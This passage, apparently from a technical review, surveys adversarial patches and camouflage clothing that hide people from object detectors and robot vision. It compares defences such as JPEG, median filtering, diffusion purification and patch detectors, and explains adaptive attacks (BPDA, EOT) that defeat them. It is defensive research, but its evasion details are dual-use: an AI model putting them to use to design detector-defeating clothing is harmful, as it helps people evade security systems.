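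All these patches were pasted into image files, so no printer or camera had altered their patterns. A printed patch would probably contain less of the speckle that the median filter removes well.

### How large a change must be to survive JPEG

JPEG's rounding explains part of these results. Suppose a patch moves every pixel up or down by 100 levels at random. Like the random 8-level perturbation in the earlier example, this change spreads over all 64 coefficients, but it typically contributes about 100 to each. Rounding therefore removes it only where the rounding step is larger than 200.

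At quality 50, the largest step in the standard brightness table is 121, so JPEG keeps a typical patch coefficient of 100 at all 64 positions. At quality 10, the steps are five times larger, capped at 255 in most software, and JPEG removes that coefficient at 39 positions. The 8-level perturbation loses its typical coefficient at more positions, 53, even at quality 50.

The calculation does not fully explain why JPEG at quality 30 restored accuracy to 45% with the 2% patch, since only one brightness step exceeds 200 at that setting. JPEG stores colour more coarsely than brightness, which probably explains some of the recovery, and a patch can also stop working long before it disappears.

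Evidence of such a threshold comes from robotics. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their patch was 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the wrist camera's view. They measured the share of tasks that the robot failed with the patch in view but would otherwise have completed.

When Tae and Lee limited the patch to about 13 levels from plain grey, it caused no more than 8.2% of these tasks to fail, but with a limit of about 26 levels it caused 97% to fail. A filter can therefore stop such a patch without erasing it, if it weakens the patch enough. However, they optimised a new patch for each limit, so their figures do not predict exactly what happens when a filter weakens a finished patch.

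Light also changes a patch's amplitude. In the earlier example of a road sign in shade, a patch kept 40% of its contrast, so a pattern that moved each pixel by 100 levels at full contrast would move it by 40. At quality 50, JPEG would remove a coefficient of 40 at 19 of the 64 positions, but it would remove none at full contrast. A print could therefore survive compression in sunlight and lose some of its effect in shade.

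### Do patches depend on fine detail?

Naseer and colleagues describe patches as high-frequency noise (fine detail) concentrated in one place. This fits the speckled patches they tested. If every patch were like this, a median filter would be a reasonable general defence, at least against an attacker who did not expect it.

Research on bounded perturbations suggests that an attack does not need fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave at a time to images and measured a classifier's error rate. An ordinary classifier was sensitive to nearly every frequency except the very lowest. A single strong wave could cut accuracy on ImageNet to below 10% while leaving the picture recognisable.

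Yin and colleagues also found that standard attacks on an ordinary classifier produced perturbations with more fine detail than photographs have. But they argue that an attacker who looked for errors at low frequencies would easily find them, so a defence that removes fine detail should not be expected to stop a determined attacker. When they attacked a classifier trained on attacked images, the perturbations shifted towards lower frequencies.

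In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted an attack's search to the lowest eighth of spatial frequencies in each direction, leaving 1/64 of the usual frequency components. The attack still succeeded on every image, though the mean squared change was about 2.5 times larger than without the restriction. When they kept only the lowest 1/32 in each direction, the success rate fell to 56%.

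Their images were 224 pixels wide, so the finest wave in the successful version took eight pixels to complete half a cycle. The coarse wave in the earlier JPEG example was equally wide, and it was slightly stronger after compression. They report that low-frequency attacks can get past JPEG and bit-depth reduction even when the attacker does not know which defence is in use.

The frequencies that attacks use also depend on the images. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that attacks on ordinary classifiers concentrated on fine detail for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but on low and middle frequencies for ImageNet. They argue that early successes with JPEG and blurring, mostly on CIFAR-10, led researchers to believe that adversarial examples were high-frequency noise. Consistent with this, Das and colleagues recovered more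 of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet under one-step attacks.

Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies in patches, whereas the three studies above examined faint changes to whole images. They compared patches from five attack methods, two of which produce natural-looking ones. The natural-looking patches evaded most defences more successfully, although the two groups differed little in high-frequency content. Earlier researchers had suggested that natural-looking patches are harder to detect because their fine detail resembles the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues instead attribute the evasion to a difference in the overall distribution of the images, which makes natural-looking patches unlike the patches that many defences learned from.

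Their result is good evidence that fine detail does not explain why natural-looking patches are harder to stop. Patches of both kinds may still contain more fine detail than an ordinary shirt. Naseer and colleagues' description can therefore be right about the patches they pasted into files but still be a poor definition of patches in general. An attacker can make a patch from broad areas of colour, and designers of printed patches have good reason to do so.

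Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, tried to make patches rely more on coarse detail. They started from the method behind the 2019 cardboard patch and added a mask that adjusted the weight of each frequency during the first part of the optimisation. Against YOLOv3, success on small figures rose from 83.0% to 87.2%, while success on large figures hardly changed. One would expect coarse detail to help on small figures, because software shrinks the patch most there.

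### Whether the designer trained for filtering

Designers train worn patches for varied conditions, but the patches used in filter tests are often not prepared for blur and resizing. For example, the LaVAN patches in Naseer and colleagues' comparison only had to work on one image, in one position and at one size.

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) attacked the object detector Faster R-CNN on 1,000 images from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. A patch of 100 × 100 pixels, optimised for a random position in each image, lowered the detector's mean average precision (mAP) from 49.0% to 14.4%. JPEG compression at quality 50 raised mAP to 37.2%, and a smoothing filter with a window of 3 raised it to 38.1%, so each recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

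On xView, a set of overhead images, a patch of the same size lowered mAP from 27.2% to 5.3%. JPEG raised it to 15.9%, recovering about half of the loss, and smoothing raised it to 12.4%, recovering about a third. Objects in overhead images are often only a few pixels across, which may explain why smoothing helped less. Smoothing also lowered mAP on clean overhead images from 27.2% to 21.8%, a larger loss than on COCO.

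Tae and Lee's robot patch had to work in many scenes, but always at the same place and size in the camera's view. Without a defence, the patch made the robot fail almost every task it could otherwise complete. Tae and Lee then compressed the images at five quality levels and ran 100 trials at each level in each of four task groups.

At quality 75 and above, the patch still caused 75–100% failure in two groups of tasks and 38–94% in a third. At quality 50 and below, it caused only 0–12% failure in all three. In the fourth group, which consists of longer tasks, the failure rate stayed at 16–21% even under the strongest compression. Some of those failures may not be due to the optimised pattern, because a patch of random colours also caused more failures on the long tasks than elsewhere, 8.8% on average. Without a patch, the robot completed 71–100% of tasks under compression, so compression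 alone did not stop it from working.

A person patch trained for several sizes gave a different result. Lei and colleagues pasted patches onto people in COCO photographs, scaled them to fit and tested them, then saved the patch as a JPEG file, reloaded it and tested again. The table gives their results for the 2019 cardboard method against YOLOv3, grouped by the person's height as a share of the image's height.

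| Height of the person | Missed without a patch | ASR with the patch | ASR after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 20.7% | 83.0% | 71.1% |
| 30–60% | 13.6% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| Over 60% | 19.3% | 97.0% | 93.0% |

JPEG compression reduced the patch's success rate by 4 percentage points on large figures and 12 on small ones. The detector missed 17.8% of people without a patch. With these misses subtracted, the patch kept about 95% of its effect on large figures and 81% on small ones.

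This is weak evidence about JPEG as a defence, because Lei and colleagues compressed only the patch file and do not state the JPEG quality. A defender would compress the whole frame, after the patch had shrunk to its final size. The file was 950 × 950 pixels, so JPEG removed detail that would mostly have disappeared anyway when the software scaled the patch down to fit a small figure. By that reasoning, the drop should have been smallest for small figures, but it was largest for them. Perhaps the patch only just hid many of them, so weakening it slightly let the detector find them again.

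Their results for their own patch are harder to use because its success rates after JPEG compression are within 0.01 percentage points of those they list for an uncompressed variant of the same patch. This match may be due to a copying error.

A patch trained to survive one kind of change may not survive another. Brown and colleagues' method trains a patch for different positions, angles and sizes, yet JPEG compression at quality 30 restored the right label in 45% of Naseer and colleagues' images. Training a patch with random blur could plausibly help it survive filters, but none of these studies measured the benefit. A useful experiment would train the same patch with and without random blur, then filter both versions.

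### Compression before the detector

Compressing a JPEG a second time has little effect if nothing else has changed. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 400 with a step of 99 came back as 396. The second compression divides 396 by 99, which gives exactly 4, so the coefficient stays at 396. The decoder may still introduce small errors when it rounds pixel values.

*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) finds patches by compressing an image again at several quality levels and measuring how much each region changes. A region changes least when the new quality is close to the quality at which it was compressed before, so a patch pasted in from another file may stand out from its surroundings. Jing and colleagues say this cue can be weaker for a printed patch, because the camera captures the patch and the scene together. This supports the idea that the camera's processing affects both alike,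 but they did not test whether a second compression weakens a filmed patch.

The argument also depends on the two compressions working at the same resolution. In the CCTV example, the camera compresses a frame 1,920 pixels wide, and the detector's software then shrinks it to 640. The finest pattern the small image can hold repeats every two pixels, or every six pixels in the camera's frame, which is fairly coarse for the camera's compression. In JPEG's standard brightness table at quality 50, the quantization steps for nearby frequencies are between 16 and 29.

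If a defender then compresses the small image, the same pattern falls at the finest frequency, where the step is 99, so the second compression can remove detail that the first one kept. This may help more than compressing the full-size frame again, which does little. The filter tests described here did not include compressing, shrinking and then compressing again, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

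A worn patch that works on compressed video has already survived the camera's compression. Patches in digital tests usually have not been through any compression, so these tests may overstate how much JPEG would weaken the patches that succeed in practice.

### Optimising through the filter

With a filter in front of the detector, a white-box attacker's calculation of how each pixel affects the score has to pass through the filter as well. If g is the filter and f is the detector's score, the chain rule of calculus gives

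∇f(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇f(z), where z = g(x)

The left side is the effect of each original pixel on the final score, which is what the attacker wants to know. On the right, ∇f(z) is the effect of each filtered pixel on the score, and J(x) is a table of how each filtered pixel changes with each original pixel.

Rounding makes this calculation almost useless. With a step of 99, for example, JPEG coefficients of 60 and 61 both become 99, so the calculated effect of changing 60 to 61 is zero.

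Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced it in 2018. As Naseer and colleagues explain, it relies on the fact that a filtered image still looks much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the real filter and the real detector to obtain the score. When tracing the score back to the pixels, the attacker pretends that the filter changed nothing and uses

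∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z)

In the example, the approximation might indicate that the coefficient should be larger. Each round of optimisation raises it a little, from 60 to 61 and so on. This has no visible effect until the coefficient passes 148.5, when it rounds to two steps and returns as 198. The next run through the real filter includes that change, so the attacker can measure whether it helped. If the filter's settings are random, the attacker can average over many random draws, as in EOT.

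The approximation works best when the filter changes the image only slightly. This is a problem for defenders, because they need a filter that barely changes ordinary images to keep the detector accurate.

Naseer and colleagues tested BPDA on 1,000 images with LaVAN patches covering 2% of each image. The attack succeeded on 88% of the images without a defence, 73% with JPEG compression at quality 30, 75% with the median filter, 78% with total variation minimisation and 83% with bit-depth reduction to 3 bits. The attacker used the same number of optimisation steps in each case. The median filter had been far better than JPEG against an attacker who had not prepared for the defences, but it was slightly less effective than JPEG against BPDA.

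Naseer and colleagues point out that an attacker using BPDA has fewer values to change when limited to a patch. A 42 × 42 patch contains 5,292 colour values, compared with 268,203 in the whole image. Larger patches give the attacker more values to change. Naseer and colleagues' defence, which finds and smooths busy regions, held the attack to 18%, although Zheng and colleagues found that attackers can get past it more easily by making the patch smoother.

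Liu and colleagues used BPDA against the same two filters in their detector test. The figures are mAP on COCO with a 100 × 100-pixel patch.

| Filter | No patch | Attacker unaware of the filter | Attacker using BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 45.6% | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing, window of 3 | 46.0% | 38.1% | 17.5% |

JPEG compression raised mAP by only 3.6 points against the prepared attacker, compared with no defence. It lowered mAP by almost as much, 3.4 points, on images without a patch.

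JPEG was a more effective defence in the robot study. At quality 50, Tae and Lee's original patch caused only 2% of the otherwise achievable tasks to fail. When they included JPEG in the optimisation, the failure rate rose to 28.7%, still far below the nearly 100% they achieved without compression. They describe JPEG as a simple but incomplete mitigation.

That is a fair reading, but the 28.7% comes from a single attack at one quality setting. A more effective optimisation might do better, so the figure is a minimum for what a prepared attacker can achieve. The attacker also may not need to know the exact filter. They can add compression at random quality levels to the other changes in EOT to prepare the pattern for a range of likely settings.

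### From pasted patches to printed ones

Photographs of printed patches provide a more realistic test. *APRICOT* (2019) contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, which 20 volunteers took in ordinary surroundings. These patches make a detector report an object that is not there, so they do not test whether filters can reveal a person hidden by a patch.

Liu and colleagues tried JPEG and smoothing on 138 of the photographs. Even without a defence, the patches succeeded in only 11 of them (7.97%). Their own defence, which finds and covers patches, reduced this to 3, and neither filter did better. With so few successful attacks, a difference of one or two photographs is weak evidence about which filter is best.

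Jing and colleagues tested Jedi on the same collection. This defence looks for regions with an unusual amount of information and reconstructs them. In their example, Jedi failed to find the patch. It still lowered the patches' overall success rate, which they attribute to the resizing inside the defence. If they are right, resizing an image can be enough to stop some printed patches, though the patches in this set seldom worked even without a defence.

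Worn patterns are a larger gap in the evidence. Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels, producing 540 frames, but tested only defences made for patches, not plain JPEG or denoising. Liu and colleagues and Jing and colleagues did not test these filters on patterned clothing either. We therefore have to infer the likely effect on a shirt from how the filters behave.

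Near a doorway, the 40 cm print from the CCTV example is about 51 pixels wide in the detector's input, so broad bands of colour can each cover several pixels. A 3 × 3 median filter leaves straight stripes two pixels wide unchanged, and JPEG at quality 50 preserves bands with strong contrast. Both would probably leave such a print largely intact.

When the same camera covers a scene 20 metres wide, the print is only about 13 pixels across. Stronger smoothing could now blur the bands together, but a person 170 cm tall is only about 54 pixels high in the same image, so the smoothing would also blur the arms, legs and outline that the detector uses to find the person. Filtering is more likely to work when the print is dim or in shade, or when its designer relied on fine texture and did not prepare it for the camera. In those cases, the camera and the resizing may already have weakened the pattern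 before filtering.

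## Diffusion models as denoisers

Liao and colleagues had to train their denoiser on attacked images, but a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, trains on ordinary photographs. During training, software adds random noise to a photograph, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in many small steps.

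Purification applies the same steps to an existing image. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the image, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to the classifier. If the noise masks the adversarial pattern, the model should rebuild a likely natural image without that pattern.

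### How much noise a patch can survive

DiffPure first computes a noisy image:

x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · n

Here x_a is the attacked image and n is random noise with a variance of 1, drawn separately for each pixel value. The noise level t* runs from 0 to 1, and α falls from 1 to almost 0 as t* rises, so the image fades as the noise grows.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. But noise also erases what the picture shows, so they kept the noise level low, at 0.1 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet. When attacks changed pixel values by at most 8 levels, a classifier behind DiffPure was 70.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.0% on clean images. On ImageNet, with changes of at most 4 levels, one classifier behind DiffPure was 40.9% accurate, against 37.9% for the best comparable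 classifier trained on attacked images. They tested bounded perturbations and slight warping of the image, but no patches.

Diffusion models usually work on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, so a change of 8 levels out of 255 is about 0.063. A t* of 0.1 gives noise with a variance of roughly 0.1. The noise then has a standard deviation of about √0.1, or 0.32, and the image's pixel values are multiplied by about √0.9, or 0.95.

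| | Size before | Size after fading | Standard deviations of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation of 8 levels | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.2 |
| Patch contrast of about 100 levels | 0.8 | 0.76 | 2.4 |

The noise hides the perturbation at any single pixel but leaves the patch plainly visible. The noise variance would have to be about 95% to make the patch as faint as the perturbation. A dark coat may also differ from a pale wall by 0.8, so that much noise would hide the wearer too.

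Broad shapes survive even more noise, because the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel and averages out over an area. Over a block of 10 × 10 pixels, the average is typically a tenth as large as the noise in a single pixel. This helps the model recover a person's outline, but also the broad bands of colour in a printed pattern.

*DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested DiffPure on images with patches at four noise levels. At 0.15 and 0.5 the patch remained, while at 0.7 and 0.9 the scene lost its structure. The paper concluded that no level would both remove the patch and keep the scene.

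A model that rebuilds a likely photograph is also unlikely to remove a printed pattern, because a person in a brightly patterned shirt could easily appear in a natural image, unlike faint speckle across the whole picture. The print was physically in front of the camera, so it shares the scene's light, blur and folds. Kang and colleagues offer a different explanation for patches in general. They suggest that diffusion models handle a patch badly because it is far more complex than the noise in real photographs, or because it is out of place in the scene. This explanation is plausible for a speckled square pasted over a bird, but less so for camouflage on a jacket.

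However, a patch can stop working without disappearing. *DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested toaster-type patches on the ConvNeXt classifier, with an attacker who had not prepared for any defence. Accuracy on patched images was 4.7% without a defence, 74.3% with DiffPure and 74.9% with JPEG compression. DiffPure took 8.59 seconds per image and did no better than JPEG. Both defences lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.9% to about 77%.

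The results change when the attacker takes the filter into account. Kang and colleagues used BPDA, which optimises an attack through a filter, on 512 images that the Inception v3 classifier had labelled correctly. Against toaster-type patches, the classifier's accuracy was 10.5% with DiffPure and 0.4% with JPEG compression.

### Finding the patch and regenerating it

Later defenses use diffusion models to find the patch and regenerate only that region, so they do not need to add heavy noise to the rest of the image.

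**DIFFender.** Kang and colleagues noticed that at a noise level of about 0.5, a diffusion model restored the background consistently but redrew the patch differently each time. DIFFender uses this inconsistency to find the patch. It adds noise to the image and makes two one-step reconstructions, one guided by a text prompt such as "adversarial" and one without a prompt. It repeats this three times, averages the differences between the two reconstructions, and marks the regions where the average is large. A full run of the diffusion model then fills in the marked regions from their surroundings. DIFFender's prompts were tuned on only eight attacked images.

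In the BPDA test with averaging over the random noise, DIFFender kept accuracy at 88.3% against toaster-type patches and 71.9% against LaVAN patches. Most of the benefit came from finding the patch. When the designers only blanked out the marked region, accuracy was 84.0% and 66.8%. DIFFender helped much less against realistic stickers that an attacker placed where they did the most harm, raising accuracy from 39.8% to 53.5%. This fits the view that a plausible object is harder for a diffusion model to single out.

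Kang and colleagues also put printed stickers on objects from ten categories. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 80.9% when the objects were viewed from the front, and was between 73.8% and 77.7% at other angles and distances. These tests measured object classification, so they provide little evidence about detecting a person in patterned clothes.

**DiffPAD**, by Fu and colleagues, shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, then uses a diffusion model to restore the lost detail. This usually changes the patch more than the background. Fu and colleagues proved that an upper limit on this change grows in proportion to the patch's area, and DiffPAD estimates the patch's size from the measured change. It then slides a square of that size over the image, picks the position with the most changed pixels and regenerates the square.

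Against attackers who did not account for it, DiffPAD raised ConvNeXt's accuracy to about 82% on both types of patch. Under BPDA, Inception v3 with DiffPAD was 90.0% accurate against toaster-type patches and 88.3% against LaVAN. The method took 2.45 seconds per image. It assumes a single patch that fits inside a square, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail for shapes such as glasses frames. A patterned outfit would be harder still, since a square covering it would also cover most of the wearer.

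**DisPatch.** Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, designed their method for object detectors. They divide the image into a 32 × 32 checkerboard. A diffusion model regenerates the white squares using the black ones as context, then regenerates the black squares using the white ones. Together the two passes give a complete new image, Ĩ. The software measures how much each pixel has changed and sorts the pixels into two groups, those that changed a lot and those that changed little. The detector receives

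A ⊙ Ĩ + (1 − A) ⊙ I

where I is the original image and A is 1 for pixels that changed a lot and 0 elsewhere. Because the sorting always produces two groups, DisPatch replaces part of every image, even one without a patch.

Ma and colleagues pasted patterns onto people in the Inria photographs and measured the detectors' AP.

| Pattern | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 with DisPatch | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN with DisPatch |
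|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 93.4% | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| 2019 cardboard type | 49.8% | 90.3% | 51.0% | 93.2% |
| NatPatch | 70.7% | 84.0% | 71.3% | 90.6% |
| AdvTexture | 74.7% | 87.3% | 59.8% | 81.8% |

The weakest result was against AdvTexture on Faster R-CNN, where PAD, the defence based on repeated compression, reached 88.8%. When a pattern covers much of a garment, the squares next to a missing one often contain the same pattern, so the model may continue the pattern. Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that AP rose on clean images because the diffusion model and the detectors had trained on the same dataset, COCO. An operator whose camera produces quite different pictures might not see that gain.

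They also filmed a person with a printed patch about 30 cm wide and tested 600 frames. The ASR fell from 80–100% to 17–26% against YOLOv3, depending on the setting, and from about 40% to at most 9% against Faster R-CNN. They counted any person box with a confidence of 0.9 or less as a miss, which is very strict and raises every ASR. They also gave no figures for the same person without the patch. The large drop still suggests that the defence works on this kind of print when the attacker has not prepared for it.

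DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. Live video at 25 frames per second would need about eight A100s for each camera. Ma and colleagues recommend it mainly for recorded footage, for example when investigators search for a suspect.

To imitate an informed attacker, Ma and colleagues added a second goal to the optimisation: the patch should look the same after regeneration, so that DisPatch would not mark it. The two goals conflicted. At the lowest setting they tried for the second goal, the cardboard-type patch became much weaker, and YOLOv3's AP without a defence rose from 49.8% to 76.1%. With DisPatch, AP stayed at about 90%. But an attacker only needs the patch to hide the wearer after DisPatch has processed the image, even if the patch looks different by then. Ma and colleagues did not report optimising for this through the whole system.

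### The dispute over adaptive attacks

Diffusion defences are hard to test for two reasons. Calculating exactly how each pixel affects the result requires working back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. The noise also differs on every run, so an attack optimised for one run may fail on the next.

In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) argued that weak attacks had made DiffPure look stronger than it was. They collected results for the same CIFAR-10 test, with perturbations of at most 8 levels. DiffPure's accuracy was 81.4% under BPDA, 71.3% under the attack that Nie and colleagues used, and 51.1% under a 2023 attack by Lee and Kim. Li and colleagues' own attack, which averaged the full gradient over 20 random runs at each of 200 steps, reduced accuracy to 45.8%. Doubling the number of runs or steps made almost no difference.

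Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, let the attacker know the exact noise that the defence would use. Accuracy fell from 71.9% with unknown noise to 23.7% with known noise on CIFAR-10, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. They attribute the difference to randomness, which hides the best direction of attack. Averaging over many runs, as in EOT, only partly solves this, because the average direction still differs greatly from the best one for any particular run.

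They also found that purification more than tripled the average distance between attacked images and their clean originals on CIFAR-10, contrary to the common explanation that it brings them closer together. The protection that remains when the noise is known seems to come from geometric compression, meaning that for a fixed draw of noise, the model maps slightly different images to nearly the same output.

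Whether protection from randomness should count depends on the attacker. Liu and Wei count only the protection that remains when the attacker knows the noise as genuine robustness, which is the safer measure of the model's own contribution. But someone who prints a shirt cannot know what noise a camera system will draw months later. The shirt also has to work in frame after frame, each with new noise, because a single detection may be enough to trigger an alarm. Randomness could therefore give a CCTV operator real protection, although Liu and Wei predict that attacks that estimate the best direction more accurately would reduce it.

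Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, also found evidence of a benefit that does not depend on randomness. They tested neural networks that compress and rebuild images without using random noise. Some of these networks invent realistic detail, such as the texture of leaves. Under adaptive attacks of at most 4 levels on ImageNet, a classifier's accuracy was 34.5% with one network set for high realism, 16.3% with the same network set for low realism, and 5.2% with JPEG. They also checked whether the realistic networks were merely hiding the gradient from the attacker and concluded that the networks were not.

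The advantage shrank as the attack grew stronger. At 16 levels, the same network kept only 8.0% accuracy with high realism and 4.1% with low realism. Räber and colleagues used only 10 optimisation steps by default, and they left out diffusion models because testing them at that scale would have taken too much compute. Their result makes it plausible that realistic reconstruction helps DiffPure, but they did not test this directly.

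Keeping the defence secret may not help much either, because the attacker apparently only has to prepare for some purifier, not the exact one in use. In Li and colleagues' tests on photographs of house numbers, attackers who did not know about DiffPure barely reduced its accuracy, from 93.9% to an average of 92.2%. But in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) optimised their attack through one diffusion purifier and tried it on eight other defences, including DiffPure, JPEG and simple filters. With changes of at most 4 levels, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, though all the systems shared the same classifier, which made the attacker's task easier.

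The main tests on both sides of this dispute used bounded perturbations. Li et al. added some patch-like attacks, but only by attackers without access to the defence. Kang et al., Fu et al. and Ma et al. did test patches, but with weaker adaptive attacks than those that lowered the estimates for DiffPure. DIFFender's 88.3% and DiffPAD's 90.0% come from tests with BPDA, which gave DiffPure 81.4% when a full calculation gave 45.8%. BPDA also assumes that the defence leaves the image almost unchanged, which is false in the region that these methods replace. An attack on the step that finds the patch might do much better, so the published figures are best read as upper limits on how well these defences would hold up against a prepared attacker.

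## Defences that find the patch and remove it

DIFFender, DiffPAD and DisPatch all use a diffusion model to find a patch before repairing the image. Most other defences designed for patches take the same two steps but find the patch more cheaply. From an image x, the software computes a mask M, which is 1 wherever it suspects a patch and 0 elsewhere, and gives the detector

(1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ r

This has the same form as the formula for applying a patch, except that the defender chooses the new content, r. The new content can be plain black or grey, a blurred copy of the region, or a repainting based on the surroundings.

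Zheng and colleagues tested nine defences, filling the area of the removed patch with black, grey or repainted image content, and found only small differences overall. Black worked better than grey, and repainting helped some defences but not others. A detector can often find a person whose patch has been replaced by a black square on the chest, as long as the head and limbs are still visible.

The main difficulty is computing the mask. Each method relies on a property that patches usually have and ordinary scenes usually lack. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), for example, relies on patches being highly textured and unlike natural images. An attacker who knows the property can try to design a patch without it, so the value of a defence depends on how much less effective that patch is.

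### Steep edges and high entropy

Local gradients smoothing (LGS), the defence by Naseer and colleagues, looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It measures the steepness at each pixel as

‖∇x‖ = √( (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² )

where a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions. It then rescales the result to a value g between 0 and 1 and keeps only those 15 × 15 pixel blocks whose average g is above 0.1. Inside these blocks, it multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, or by zero if that is negative. At the strongest setting, λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its value, and one with g above 0.44 turns black.

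In the filter comparison described earlier, LGS did better than the median filter. Accuracy with LGS was 70.9% against LaVAN patches covering 2% of the image and 90.5% against toaster patches. LGS lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.6% to 71.1%.

To evade LGS, an attacker has to avoid abrupt changes in the pattern. This barely restricts the designer of a worn pattern, because the objective already penalises total variation and the camera softens edges. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues considered the smoothing step too weak to remove most current patches. In their tests, they used LGS only to locate the patch, which they then replaced with a plain fill.

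Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, instead measure how unpredictable the pixel values are in a small window that slides across the image. They use Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of the window's pixels that have value v. A window with a single shade has 0 bits of entropy, one split evenly between two shades has 1 bit, and one in which all 256 values are equally common has 8 bits. On average, the patches they examined had at least 30% more entropy than pieces of ordinary photographs, but the two ranges overlapped.

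Jedi marks windows whose entropy is well above the average for clean images, adjusting the threshold to each picture. These windows often cover only part of a patch, so a small neural network completes the shape. Jedi then repaints the area from its edges inwards. On an indoor dataset, it raised a detector's AP from 39.6% to 88.2%, close to the 91.5% the detector achieved without patches. On the outdoor Inria photographs, where the backgrounds also have high entropy, AP rose only from 12.2% to 28.0%, compared with 53.2% without patches.

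Tarchoun and colleagues tested how much an attack weakens when its patch has to avoid high entropy. They repeatedly merged similar colours during the optimisation to keep the patch's entropy under a limit, and its success rate fell from 64% to 8%. They suggest that a patch may need high entropy because it has to fit a lot of information into a small area, but they acknowledge that this is unproven. Their test used an image classifier. Merging colours by trial and error is also a crude way to search for a low-entropy patch, so the success rate might fall less with a better method.

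A garment also offers much more area than a patch. AdvCaT, the camouflage clothing from 2023, uses only four colours. Entropy depends on how often each value occurs, so four flat colours have at most 2 bits in any arrangement, though shadows and camera noise add to this. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested AdvCaT in rendered scenes in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. They optimised it against Faster R-CNN with Jedi in place, and the detector's AP was 0.7%.

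### Models trained to recognise patches

Other defences use a model trained on examples of patches. Segment and Complete (SAC), by Liu and colleagues, uses a segmentation network to mark patch pixels and then completes the patch's shape. NAPGuard uses an object detector that draws a box around each patch. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, neither defence lowered person AP on clean images by more than 0.02 percentage points.

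Patches used in training are easy to recognise. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained simple classifiers on features from a standard neural network. The best of these distinguished patched photographs from clean ones with 99–100% accuracy on COCO when tested on the same patch used in training. Kumar and Agarwal report that networks from earlier work mostly failed to generalise.

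An attacker can therefore avoid such a defence with a pattern unlike the training examples, which may take very little effort. With SAC in place, person AP was only 4.2% against the pattern from *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, which was not in SAC's training set. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own, more varied collection of patches, which also did not include this pattern, AP was 71.3%. The same retraining raised NAPGuard's AP from 52.2% to 73.2%. But retraining NAPGuard on the photographs in *APRICOT* lowered its AP to 43.9%, so more examples help only if they are varied enough.

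SAC and NAPGuard are neural networks, so a white-box attacker can target them more directly by optimising a pattern to lower their scores along with the person score. The pattern then has to satisfy two goals, which may weaken it.

### Regions that do not match the picture

PAD, by Jing and colleagues, needs no training on patches. It measures the compression differences described earlier and also mutual information, which is how well the pixels in one region predict those in neighbouring regions. Mutual information is usually low between a patch and its surroundings. A large general-purpose segmentation model, Segment Anything, then outlines the suspicious region.

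To avoid PAD, a patch would have to match both the content and the compression of the scene around it, which is a severe restriction on a sticker that has to work in many places. Patterned clothing may avoid PAD more easily, because each part of the pattern is mostly surrounded by more of it, and the camera compresses the whole scene together. *DISPATCH* reports that PAD did well against AdvTexture, but the pattern in those tests was pasted into photographs.

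NutNet, a defence from 2024, splits the image into pieces and redraws each one with a small neural network trained to redraw only pieces of clean images well. It then greys out any piece that the network redraws badly. To evade it, an attacker would need a pattern that the network can redraw well, which probably means one that looks like part of an ordinary photograph. Natural-looking patches come close to this, but they are usually much weaker.

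### Clipping large features, and the effect of patch size

Feature norm clipping works inside the detector and does not mark any region. At each position in the image, the network computes a feature vector, a list of numbers describing what is there. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that patches usually produce vectors with very large norms. The norm is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The defence scales any vector that is too long down to a set limit. With a limit of 2, the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5, would shrink to (1.2, 1.6). The method has no trained parts and, according to the paper, adds very little computation.

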